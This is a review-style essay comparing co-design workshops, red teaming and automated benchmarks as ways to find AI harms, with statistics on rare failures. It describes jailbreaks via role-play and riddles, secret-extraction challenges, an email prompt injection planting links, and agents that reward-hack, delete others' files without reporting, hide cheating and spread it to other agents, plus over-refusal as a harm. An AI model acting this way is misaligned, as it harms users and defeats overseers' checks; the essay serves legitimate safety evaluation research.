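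The organisers' questions clearly matter, because people who are asked to choose between two designs have little opportunity to reject both. Brown and colleagues had earlier worked with a child welfare agency and asked staff and community members about particular design choices. According to Stapleton and colleagues, that study found general distrust of the system and recommended more transparency and better communication. Stapleton's team worked independently of any agency, asked whether anybody should use the models, and got a list of alternatives to them. The two studies had different participants, so the questions may not account for the whole difference in findings.

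Participants' views hardly changed between nearly identical surveys taken before and after the workshop, which is some evidence that the facilitators didn't talk them into their opposition. It also suggests that the workshops mostly recorded opinions people already held, and recruitment probably favoured critics. About a third of the participants came through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. The researchers excluded children under 18, and only one participant was a former foster youth. The published findings cover needless investigations of families in detail but include very little about children whom a falsely low score leaves in danger. Both are failures of the same model, and investigated parents are unlikely to give them equal attention.

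Participants can also identify a real harm but misjudge its size or its remedy. One said that the models fail 99.9% of the time, but the study contains no evidence for that figure. Ten wanted agencies to keep demographic details and postcodes out of the models so that the models would not penalise poor and Black families. But Stapleton and colleagues cite researchers who recommend using demographic data to reduce disparities. Kuo's participants disagreed with each other on the same issue. One argued that a fair housing score has to consider race, while several homeless participants preferred a score that ignores it.

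Stapleton and colleagues conclude that child welfare agencies shouldn't use predictive risk models at all. The workshops are good evidence that many of the people involved would prefer something else, but they can't show that better training or direct payments would protect children better than the models do, because nobody compared their outcomes.

### The harm of not building something

Red teams look for harm a system causes, so they have no reason to ask what people would lose without it. Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 people in the United States this question in an online survey for *Particip-AI* (2024). Respondents listed tasks for an AI system much like today's and for a more capable one five to ten years away, and picked the task they thought AI would change most. They then described in their own words what harm might follow if people misused the system for this task, if it worked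 badly, and if nobody ever built it.

About 33% thought that not building the system would limit human potential, for example by wasting people's time on drudgery, and 26% mentioned losing information or access to resources. One respondent worried about immigrants who would have trouble getting translations. Another 17% saw no harm in not building it. The more harm respondents expected from not building the system, the more likely they were to want it. This predicted their support better than the harm or benefit they expected from building it, but it is only a correlation between answers they gave within a few minutes of each other. Respondents had also chosen the task themselves, which may be why 83% thought developers should go ahead.

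Users lose out when a developer removes a useful feature or makes a model refuse too many requests, perhaps in response to a red team's report. The loss is similar when a useful system is never built, although that isn't strictly a system failure. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score unless the test also counted needless refusals, as NIST's pilot did.

Mun and colleagues also compared the harms respondents named with an expert taxonomy. Respondents added some, such as loss of trust in institutions, and described others in more detail. They seldom mentioned environmental harm or the treatment of workers who label data, both of which experts list. Each group largely left out harms that the other named, which gives some support to combining methods.

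The evidence for this is fairly thin, though. Only 5% to 6% of respondents mentioned distrust of institutions, and 1% to 2% mentioned environmental harm. Respondents considered one task at a time, so they could easily forget harms that all AI systems share, whereas the experts were listing harms of AI in general. GPT-4 sorted three quarters of the answers into categories that the researchers had created from the rest. Its agreement with human coders on the harms was decent but not excellent (a kappa of 0.62 to 0.67), so some of the smaller percentages could be far off. Respondents also had no discussion and no system to examine, so we can't tell from the survey what they would have found in a workshop.

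### Picking harms from a list

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used a much more structured survey. They recruited 251 students at two European universities, mostly from technical subjects, and gave them a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two short scenarios, written with GPT-4's help, about a biased AI system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. Students were given a role in each scenario, such as patient, job applicant, developer or hospital, and could choose from an expert list up to two harms that the bias might do to whoever held that role.

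The students mostly chose the harms one would expect. Their most common choice for patients was damage to health, whatever the bias, and for job applicants it was usually a lost opportunity. They could only choose harms from a list, so the study can't show that lay people notice anything experts overlook.

It also shows that people's answers can be unreliable when they don't hold the role they are judging. For four of the five biases in diagnosis, at least half of the answers named damage to health and well-being as a harm to the hospital. Tantalaki and colleagues read this as damage to the hospital's reputation. But health and well-being normally describe people, so the students seem at least as likely to have been thinking of the patients. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that students can't replace people with direct experience of a role, although many of the students will have been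 patients or applied for jobs.

The statistics also call for caution. Each role had only about 16 answers per bias. The researchers looked for harms that students chose unusually often for a particular bias, using a lenient threshold that about 5% of combinations would pass by chance. They checked roughly 205 combinations, so about ten should pass even if the bias made no difference, and 23 passed. One of the 23 links unrepresentative hiring data with "technology-facilitated violence" against the system's developer. It rests on 12% of the answers, or about two people, and the researchers say that some students chose this harm when a scenario contained no violence.

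GPT-4 answered the same questions as the students, but the study doesn't show whether people and software anticipate different harms from the same descriptions. The researchers pooled the two sets of answers and left the comparison for future work.

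## What do red teams and automated tests find that affected users do not?

Workshop participants can describe harms they have lived with and react to answers on a screen, but they would struggle to find failures that are very rare, appear only when thousands of cases are compared, take technical skill to provoke, or happen where users can't look. Because there are so few direct comparisons of the methods, this claim rests partly on arithmetic and partly on reasoning about what a tester would have to see or know.

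### Rare failures

Suppose 12 participants have 20 exchanges each with a chatbot, and none of the 240 answers is harmful. If the chatbot gives harmful answers at a rate p and the exchanges are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)²⁴⁰. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. For n exchanges, the highest rate that survives is the solution of

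(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For the workshop, p is about 3/240, or 1.25%. A chatbot that gave a harmful answer once in a hundred exchanges could therefore pass, and at a million exchanges a day it would give 10,000 harmful answers daily.

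The true limit is higher, because one person's 20 exchanges tend to resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where each person's exchanges form a cluster of size m and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 240 exchanges are worth about 83 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 3.6%.

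Software can send far more prompts than people can. AdvBench has 520 prompts by Kaur's count, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. The table shows how likely a test is to miss a failure completely, assuming independent trials.

| True rate of failure | 240 exchanges (workshop) | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
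| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

Existing benchmarks do much better than a workshop on failures that occur once in a thousand times, but they are nearly as blind to the rarest ones. Kaur expresses this as an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses on a given testing budget. Say a model gives harmful answers either at a rate p or at half that rate, and we think the two equally likely. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

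[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts and p = 1%, the result is 0.07, so the probability that the model has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. It falls only to 44% for p = 0.1% and to 49% for p = 0.01%, which hardly justifies running the test. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts at the 1% rate, 4,602 at 0.1% and about 46,000 at 0.01%. Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts. If the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, that many prompts can't halve the odds, even if none of them produces a failure.

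That budget is arbitrary, and a rich developer could exceed it, but the judge's mistakes would then far outnumber the rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, and the judge is a safety classifier that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The classifier will raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure.

Automated tests are much better than workshops at finding fairly rare failures, because the ceiling limits only what we can conclude when a test finds no failures. Neither method can show that the rarest failures are absent.

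A skilled attacker can get more evidence from fewer trials. Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, as much as from a clean run of about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. These success rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require trying the campaign on models whose dangers are already known. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the results. Likewise, if workshop participants couldn't get useful advice on chemical weapons from any model, their failure to get it from this one isn't evidence that it is safe.

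Workshop participants may ask what real users ask, which gives workshops one statistical advantage. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot users. On one measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. A benchmark run with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the benchmark, but the rate in ordinary use may be very different. The comparison didn't cover real attackers, whose prompts may well be closer to the benchmarks.

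### Gaps that only totals reveal

Some failures are common but invisible in any single case. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of applicants from group A and 48% of equally qualified applicants from group B. Among a million applicants from group B, 20,000 would lose a loan because of the gap. The usual formula for the number of cases an auditor needs from each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

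The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many cases.

An applicant sees only one decision. Even if ten people from each group compared their results, group B would have more approvals than group A about 38% of the time. Workshop participants can suspect a gap between groups, as the Scottish participants did with hospital admission scores, but they can't confirm it from their own experience.

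Auditors have mostly used software to look for discrimination. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of public algorithms, 21 of which looked mainly for discrimination. Only two of the 21 hired end users as testers, and both examined online prices. Eleven sent systematic queries to the system, and several used "sock puppets", programs that pose as different users. In one audit, sock puppets posing as white people saw more housing advertisements, while those posing as African Americans saw more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes. In another, Facebook showed advertisements for science and engineering careers to fewer women than men, although the advertiser had chosen gender-neutral settings. Users would miss both patterns because they see only their own advertisements and can't tell what others are shown.

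Recruitment has the same problem, because candidates don't see the lists they appear in. An audit of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters found that the results had a representative gender balance for only 50% of queries. A revised algorithm raised this to 95%, and LinkedIn adopted it worldwide.

Bandy's tally doesn't show that users are bad at noticing discrimination. The review left out nine papers because they studied people's experiences of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Users may also provide the first clue. Someone searching for her own name could easily notice an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record, but it took an analysis of 2,184 name searches to show that such advertisements tended to appear with names associated with Black people.

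Some gaps are large. The 2018 *Gender Shades* audit found that Face++, a commercial face-analysis system, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. About 20 photographs from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, so a workshop that included darker-skinned women and let them use the system might well have found it.

Red teams can measure disparities in generative AI by repeating ordinary prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested an image generator with scenes such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. The team generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people by hand. One picture of a male boss can't establish a disparity, but 50 pictures are enough to estimate the share of male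 bosses to within about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a strong stereotype, though not a gap like the lender's.

The software compares only the groups someone tells it to compare. An audit by race and gender could miss that a model treats disabled applicants worst.

### Exploits and dangerous knowledge

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products. One of these products was a video-processing service with an outdated software component, which could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. Ordinary users would not have found this flaw, because the service would have processed their videos as expected. A benchmark of prompts and answers would also have missed it, because the flaw wasn't in the AI model.

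Other attacks harm users who take no part in them. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who hides instructions for the recipient's AI assistant in an email. When the assistant summarises the inbox, it follows the instructions and includes a malicious link. The user might notice a strange link but is unlikely to work out where it came from. Outside researchers also found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by exploiting how the services transmitted them, although the answers themselves were normal.

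Dangerous capabilities can be hard to recognize. Most people can't tell, for example, whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft's red team has had to ask subject experts to assess answers in several operations. A general red team is therefore no better qualified than a workshop to judge these answers, and a workshop that included the right experts could judge them well.

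The Microsoft paper is a company's account of its own work, with five case studies chosen from its red-teaming operations. It doesn't report how often the red team found nothing, or whether anyone else had already noticed the failures. It is also evidence against a clear division of labour between red teams and affected users, since the red team played distressed chatbot users as well as attackers.

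*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) has better data on who succeeds at technical attacks. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Crucible offered 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret it had been instructed to protect. Users could type their attacks or write a program to send them.

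People who used any automation solved the challenges they tried 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for fully automated attempts and 63.1% for users who combined automated and manual sessions. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the advantage doesn't come from people automating only the easy ones. On many challenges, though, only a few people used automation.

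Automated tests have an advantage partly because they make more attempts, averaging 472.5 per session compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. In one example, a program got the secret on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Manual solutions were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. In another example, a user succeeded on the 12th attempt by disguising the request as a riddle.

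The comparison is also biased against manual testing. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so anyone who lost interest in a challenge after two tries counted as a failure of manual testing. People who can write attack software probably also know more about security. We can't tell from the figures how an equally skilled and persistent person would have done by hand.

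Even so, about 41% of the volunteers who had chosen to visit a red-teaming site never solved a challenge. A dozen people recruited for their experience of disability or homelessness would probably do no better without training.

Crucible's tasks leave out most of what makes testing for harm difficult. Each task specified what to look for, and a signed code confirmed whether users had found it. Nobody had to think of a harm or decide whether an answer was demeaning, misleading or dangerous to the person asking. The results therefore support using automation to search for threats within a known threat model, but they provide no evidence that it can identify threats outside it.

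### The people who post jailbreaks

Users do find exploits, and jailbreaks often spread through public forums. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate there much more widely than the strings of characters that optimisation software produces. Their observation doesn't show who discovered the jailbreaks, and a trick in plain English is easier to copy. Still, it is evidence against any claim that only specialists can break a chatbot, as are the attack strategies that disabled participants described in the *DisaBench* workshops.

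Jailbreaks posted on forums are weak evidence that co-design sessions would find the same exploits. People who post jailbreaks are usually trying to make the system misbehave, which is red teaming even if unpaid. Forums also have an enormous number of members, and only their successful attempts get posted.

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 red teamers in a contest it ran sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, or about 1,260 each, and 1,179 of them broke a model at least once. A random group of 12 contestants would therefore have a 97% chance of including at least one who succeeded. A workshop of 12 might also find jailbreaks if its participants were as motivated and put in as many hours. But if they sent 20 messages each, they would send 240 in total, less than a fifth of what the average contestant sent.

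The jailbreaks that spread on forums are also ones whose success users can see in the reply. The flaw Microsoft found in the video service did not show in a reply, and a forum user who obtains dangerous instructions usually can't tell whether they would work.

### What agents do out of sight

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing software, largely on its own. The user typically sees the finished work and a short report. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might appear to have fixed a program when it has only made the program pass the test.

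Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

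The main obstacle for users here is recognising failures, not how rarely they occur. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. If it cheated as often in ordinary work, 240 tasks would include about 19 cases, but the participants would have to recognise them from the finished product. In a scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The person who gave the task would have seen the extra space, while the other team would have found the file missing and might never have learned why.

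Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor the full records of what agents did during its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't consistently admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

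Experts can struggle to detect cheating even with full records. Efroni considers human inspection and language-model judges potentially unreliable, so the tests include deliberate loopholes and automatically record when an agent uses one. This detects cheating well, but only where the tester has prepared a loophole.

Misconduct can also spread between agents, in messages that no user reads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The instruction about visible tests may have encouraged the initial cheating, but it can't explain this difference. A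 workshop participant using one agent couldn't have discovered it.

Much of the difference between what red teams and affected users find depends on who can see the logs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. None of the agents in its collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine log checks could have caught them all. If organisers gave participants those logs and someone to explain them, the participants might object to conduct that the engineers had considered acceptable.

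Users report agents' misconduct when they can see it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports, of which 43.4% concern overeager agents, 6.0% reward hacking and 0.4% hidden backdoors. These shares are consistent with people mostly noticing visible overreach, although hidden backdoors may also be rarer.

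## Does the difference come from the method or from the people?

Co-design sessions and red-teaming exercises usually involve different people and different tasks, so either could explain a difference in findings. If the people matter most, a company could invite affected users to join its red team and perhaps skip the workshops. If the task matters most, the company's security staff could find much of what comes up in a workshop by discussing whom the system might hurt.

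### Four combinations of people and task

| | Adversarial task: make the system misbehave | Reflective task: discuss whom it helps or hurts |
|---|---|---|
| People the harm affects | Participatory red teaming: a few studies, only one of them large | Co-design sessions: many studies, mostly without a comparison group |
| People the harm doesn't affect | Ordinary red teaming: many studies | Experts' harm taxonomies and staff impact assessments: rarely studied as ways of finding failures |

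A person's row depends on the harm being tested for. A woman belongs in the top row when she tests a chatbot for sexism, but she may belong in the bottom row when she tests it for stereotypes about disabled people.

Two cells in the same column differ only in the people, and two in the same row differ only in the task. Google researchers ran a large experiment within the adversarial column in 2024, but there seems to be no published study in which the same affected people did both tasks on the same system. The bottom right cell is also nearly empty, although red teaming would belong there if defined, as Majumdar and colleagues do, as an exercise in questioning plans.

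The gaps matter because the effect of who takes part may depend on the task. Suppose affected people find 10 failures of fit in a discussion and 2 in an attack, while unaffected people find 4 in a discussion and 1 in an attack. Co-design with affected people then finds 9 more failures than red teaming with unaffected people. If we start from red teaming and change the people first, the count goes from 1 to 2 to 10, so the people account for 1 of the extra failures and the task for 8. If we change the task first, the count goes from 1 to 4 to 10, so the task accounts for 3 and the people for 6. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because, in this example, experience of the harm helps much more when the task lets people use it.

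### How experience becomes an attack

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for a university outside Seoul. People who attended one often face the assumption that they are less able than graduates of Seoul universities. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people aged 19 to 38 who had experienced this prejudice and asked them to make chatbots express it.

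Each participant received $38 for an online session of two to two and a half hours. After 20 minutes of training, participants had 45 minutes to attack a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. The researchers gave them templates for six kinds of attack, such as having the chatbot play a bigoted character. The examples in the templates dealt with unrelated subjects, so participants had to supply the content themselves. They also judged whether each attack had worked.

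They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. Most struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. One man who had worked as a private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then belittles the tutor to a friend on the phone. ChatGPT added its own insults, for example that the tutor looked shabby and spoke without confidence. A woman asked for a list of put-downs a snob might use, supposedly so that a friend could prepare for them.

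Participants also used their own reactions as a guide. When a reply caused the same unease as a real insult had, they pressed further.

Most of the techniques in these attacks came from the templates, and role-play was the most common. The participants supplied the scenes, the way people talk in them and a sense of which replies hurt. One participant said that someone who hasn't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". That may be true, but the study had no outsiders to compare the participants with. The prejudice is well known in South Korea, and a professional red teamer told to look for it would probably think of a sneering job interviewer, but the tutoring scene would be harder to guess.

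The success rate of 63% is hard to interpret because the participants graded their own attacks. Those more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but that would also happen if they counted more replies as biased. Many of the successes were insults that participants had asked for, and a stricter judge might say the chatbot was only following instructions.

In 17 subtler cases, the chatbot introduced a prejudice that the participant hadn't supplied, and in 27 it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised participants to overcome discrimination through their own efforts. Participants consistently rated these as harmful, though an outsider could easily have taken them as encouragement.

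### Insiders and outsiders at Google

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had already compared members of a targeted group with outsiders. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot that Google did not name. Software wrote their instructions by filling in a template with a rule to make the chatbot break, a level of aggression and a type of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest.

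Annotators then judged whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule. They were normally members of the targeted group too, but outsiders judged some of the conversations for comparison.

| Measure | Insiders | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech conversations rated as breaking the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
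| Stereotype conversations rated as breaking the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Insiders were no better than outsiders at making the chatbot break the assigned rule. Based on the p-value, the result is compatible with anything from outsiders doing about 9 percentage points better to insiders doing about 3 points better, so a large benefit from lived experience is unlikely in this task.

Insiders did judge differently from outsiders, at least on hate speech. They were more likely to object to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. So a panel made up only of insiders might also miss some failures.

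The size of the difference is uncertain. For hate speech and stereotypes combined, the paper's text gives 45% for insiders and 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39% for outsiders. Even 39% looks wrong, because outsiders scored 41% on each rule separately. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both groups, so most of the comparison is between judgements of different conversations. The insiders also included white men judging attacks on white men, which could hide a larger difference for groups that face more prejudice.

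More importantly, the instructions in *STAR* named the harm and the group, so attackers didn't have to think of a harm before testing for it. Having lived with a harm may help much more when people have to think of it themselves. Insiders broke a rule other than the assigned one in about 15% of attacks, compared with 6% for outsiders, which might mean that they came across more failures nobody had asked for. But the overall difference between the two groups in breaking any rule could be chance, and those figures probably rely on the attackers' own reports, because annotators judged only the assigned rule.

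### The same teenagers before and after a lesson

In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked the same 17 American teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions before and after a 15-minute lesson on fairness and bias. Breaking a system meant getting a result that the teenager considered wrong, disagreed with or thought might harm people.

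Inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% (13 of 114) before the lesson to 48% (31 of 64) after it. Their number more than doubled even though the second round was only about half as long. Harmful bias rose from 35% to 70% of the problems the teenagers identified, while misinformation fell from 40% to 23% and technical faults, such as illegible text, fell from 22% to 6%.

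No control group repeated the task without a lesson, and some teenagers may have run out of other ideas. But the lesson had used a wedding, a secretary and a search about Asian people as examples of bias, so the change is hardly surprising. Feffer and colleagues' simulations showed that instructions steer automated attackers, and a short lesson evidently steers people too. It can also narrow their search. Misinformation findings fell from 44 to 15, about a third fewer than the 22 expected from halving the time.

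Some findings depended on who was testing. A girl who crochets noticed that the stitches in generated pictures of garments couldn't exist. Another, who knew a lot about sharks, saw that the image generator had drawn the wrong species. Two girls at separate tables tested the slang term "brain rot", and one of them chose it because only people her age use it. An adult red team could have tested all three subjects but might not have thought of them, and most adults couldn't judge the stitches.

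Fifteen of the 17 participants had some computing experience, and several had taken AI classes, so the workshop is weaker evidence about teenagers in general.

### What the public finds when it attacks

Several large events have invited the public to red-team. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The organisers had chosen 21 topics, including demographic bias, political misinformation and claims by a chatbot to be sentient, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

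The most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Asking for a story or a role-play often worked, and so did stating something false with authority. The organisers concluded that innocent users may accidentally mislead a chatbot into telling them what they want to hear, because they also mention their opinions and personal details. If so, an adversarial exercise revealed a failure that matters to people who aren't trying to attack anything. However, the organisers inferred this from the similarity between the hackers' methods and normal conversation, and didn't observe ordinary users.

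Weidinger and colleagues made a broader comparison of what red teams and users encounter. They combined samples of conversations from DEF CON, their own exercise and Anthropic's earlier work with crowdworkers. They then added conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior, and sorted everything into 20 clusters by topic.

| Topic | Conversations flagged by users | Three red-teaming exercises combined |
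|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.8% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | 0.1% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 7% |

Most of these red teamers were not AI company staff, and many were members of the public, so the task is a more likely explanation for the gap than the people. People told to make a chatbot misbehave ask for different things than people who want advice. Conversations also varied across the red-teaming exercises in line with their instructions, and those about gender and race were most common in *STAR*.

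These are topics rather than failures, and a red team and a user could run into the same false claim while talking about different things. The conversations also came from chatbots with different features, and *STAR* didn't let its testers upload documents. These differences may partly explain the gap in software and image analysis.

Two events in late 2024 tried to recruit testers from a wider range of backgrounds. The organisers of the exercise linked to NIST's pilot invited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. Everyone worked on the same three scenarios, so their backgrounds could affect how they attacked but had little influence on which harms they looked for.

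Testers' backgrounds played a bigger role in a challenge on cultural bias that Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised across nine countries and languages. They organised it because red teaming had focused mostly on the West, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that local testers bring authentic knowledge of local norms and that their results can help build new benchmarks. This is plausible, particularly for languages the developers don't speak. But the paper doesn't compare local testers with outsiders who had the same instructions, so it can't separate the effect of local knowledge from the effect of deciding to look for local harms at all.

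### What it costs the testers

Kim and colleagues measured their participants' state of mind just before and after the 45-minute task. They report effects as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Values around 0.5 count as medium and those above 0.8 as large.

Participants' distress rose by 1.08, their negative emotions by 1.00, and their awareness of stigma by 0.71, while their regard for their own group fell by 0.47. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some began to believe that the chatbots' answers showed what society secretly thinks. One woman said of the answers, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having used his own experiences to try to get a chatbot to call him inferior.

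The researchers conclude that individual self-esteem stayed stable, but 20 people are too few to show that. Self-esteem appears to have fallen by about 0.27, but the true change could easily be zero or as large as the drop in regard for the group.

The evidence that participants benefited comes from the interviews. Many were proud of their successes, felt they were protecting others like them and said they had become more critical of AI. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes. These reactions deserve weight because participants can judge whether the experience was worthwhile. But they had volunteered and were talking to the researchers who had run the session, and their positive emotions didn't measurably increase.

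Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the distress comes from being the target, since anyone might feel worse after coaxing insults out of a chatbot for 45 minutes. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants, so the effects may have passed within hours or lasted much longer.

They excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire, such as reports of disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, suggested a risk. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed some of the people whom the prejudice had probably hurt most. The measured harm may therefore be too low for the group as a whole, and the attacks may not draw on the most revealing experiences. Any responsible organiser of participatory red teaming faces the same trade-off.

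Kim and colleagues suggest also treating good answers as achievements, so that testers don't succeed only when a chatbot insults them. A reflective task doesn't require testers to provoke insults, but it can still be painful. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) describe researchers from a targeted community spending hours reading accounts of violence and hatred towards people like themselves. The paper examines whether a language model could take over that work.

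### Can software stand in for affected people?

Felkner and colleagues started with surveys in which community members described stereotypes they had encountered. They surveyed 203 Jewish respondents and used an earlier survey of LGBTQ+ people. Human annotators extracted each stereotype as a short phrase, and the researchers inserted it into pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the targeted group, so a score of 50 is neutral.

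The researchers then had GPT-3.5 do the extraction instead and built a second version of each test. They made the task easier by giving the model the number of stereotypes the human annotators had found in each answer.

Fewer than half of the phrases were usable as they stood. For the LGBTQ+ survey, 38% were correct, 22% needed only grammatical repairs, 6% reversed the meaning of what the respondent had written and 31% weren't in the answer. Reversals were most common for lesbians, at 29%. Some reversals described women who had reported being catcalled as the ones catcalling.

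These mistakes changed the test results. Across 20 language models, scores on the human-made LGBTQ+ test accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores on the GPT-made one, compared with 73% for the Jewish tests. A developer using the GPT-made LGBTQ+ test could easily have picked the wrong model as the least biased.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would almost certainly extract the phrases far better. The stereotypes GPT-3.5 substituted when extraction failed are more relevant today. They were often drawn from a few familiar ones, such as that LGBTQ+ people are confused or promiscuous. Affected people are useful as testers partly because they can get beyond such familiar examples. A better model might know more of the less familiar ones, but this experiment can't show whether it would, because both versions of each test began with people's survey responses, which even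 a perfect extractor would need.

Testing with personas like those Deng and colleagues gave an automated attacker would not require the survey. The researchers suggest that demographic details mostly add variety to the attacks, while a stated motive, which the expert personas had, makes attacks succeed. This explanation is tentative because the expert and ordinary-user personas also differed in other ways.

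The 11 professional testers who tried the tool found it good for getting ideas. One described themselves as a product designer, and the tool suggested asking for a speech that undermined the needs of disabled people, to save time spent on accessibility. The tester hadn't thought of that, and the attack worked. But another tester said most of the prompts sounded like "outgroup" members describing a group, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to replace members of that group. The testers who edited the tool's prompts the most also had the most successes (a correlation of 0.79), so their edits probably still accounted for much of the success, although persistent testers may simply have made more edits and more attempts.

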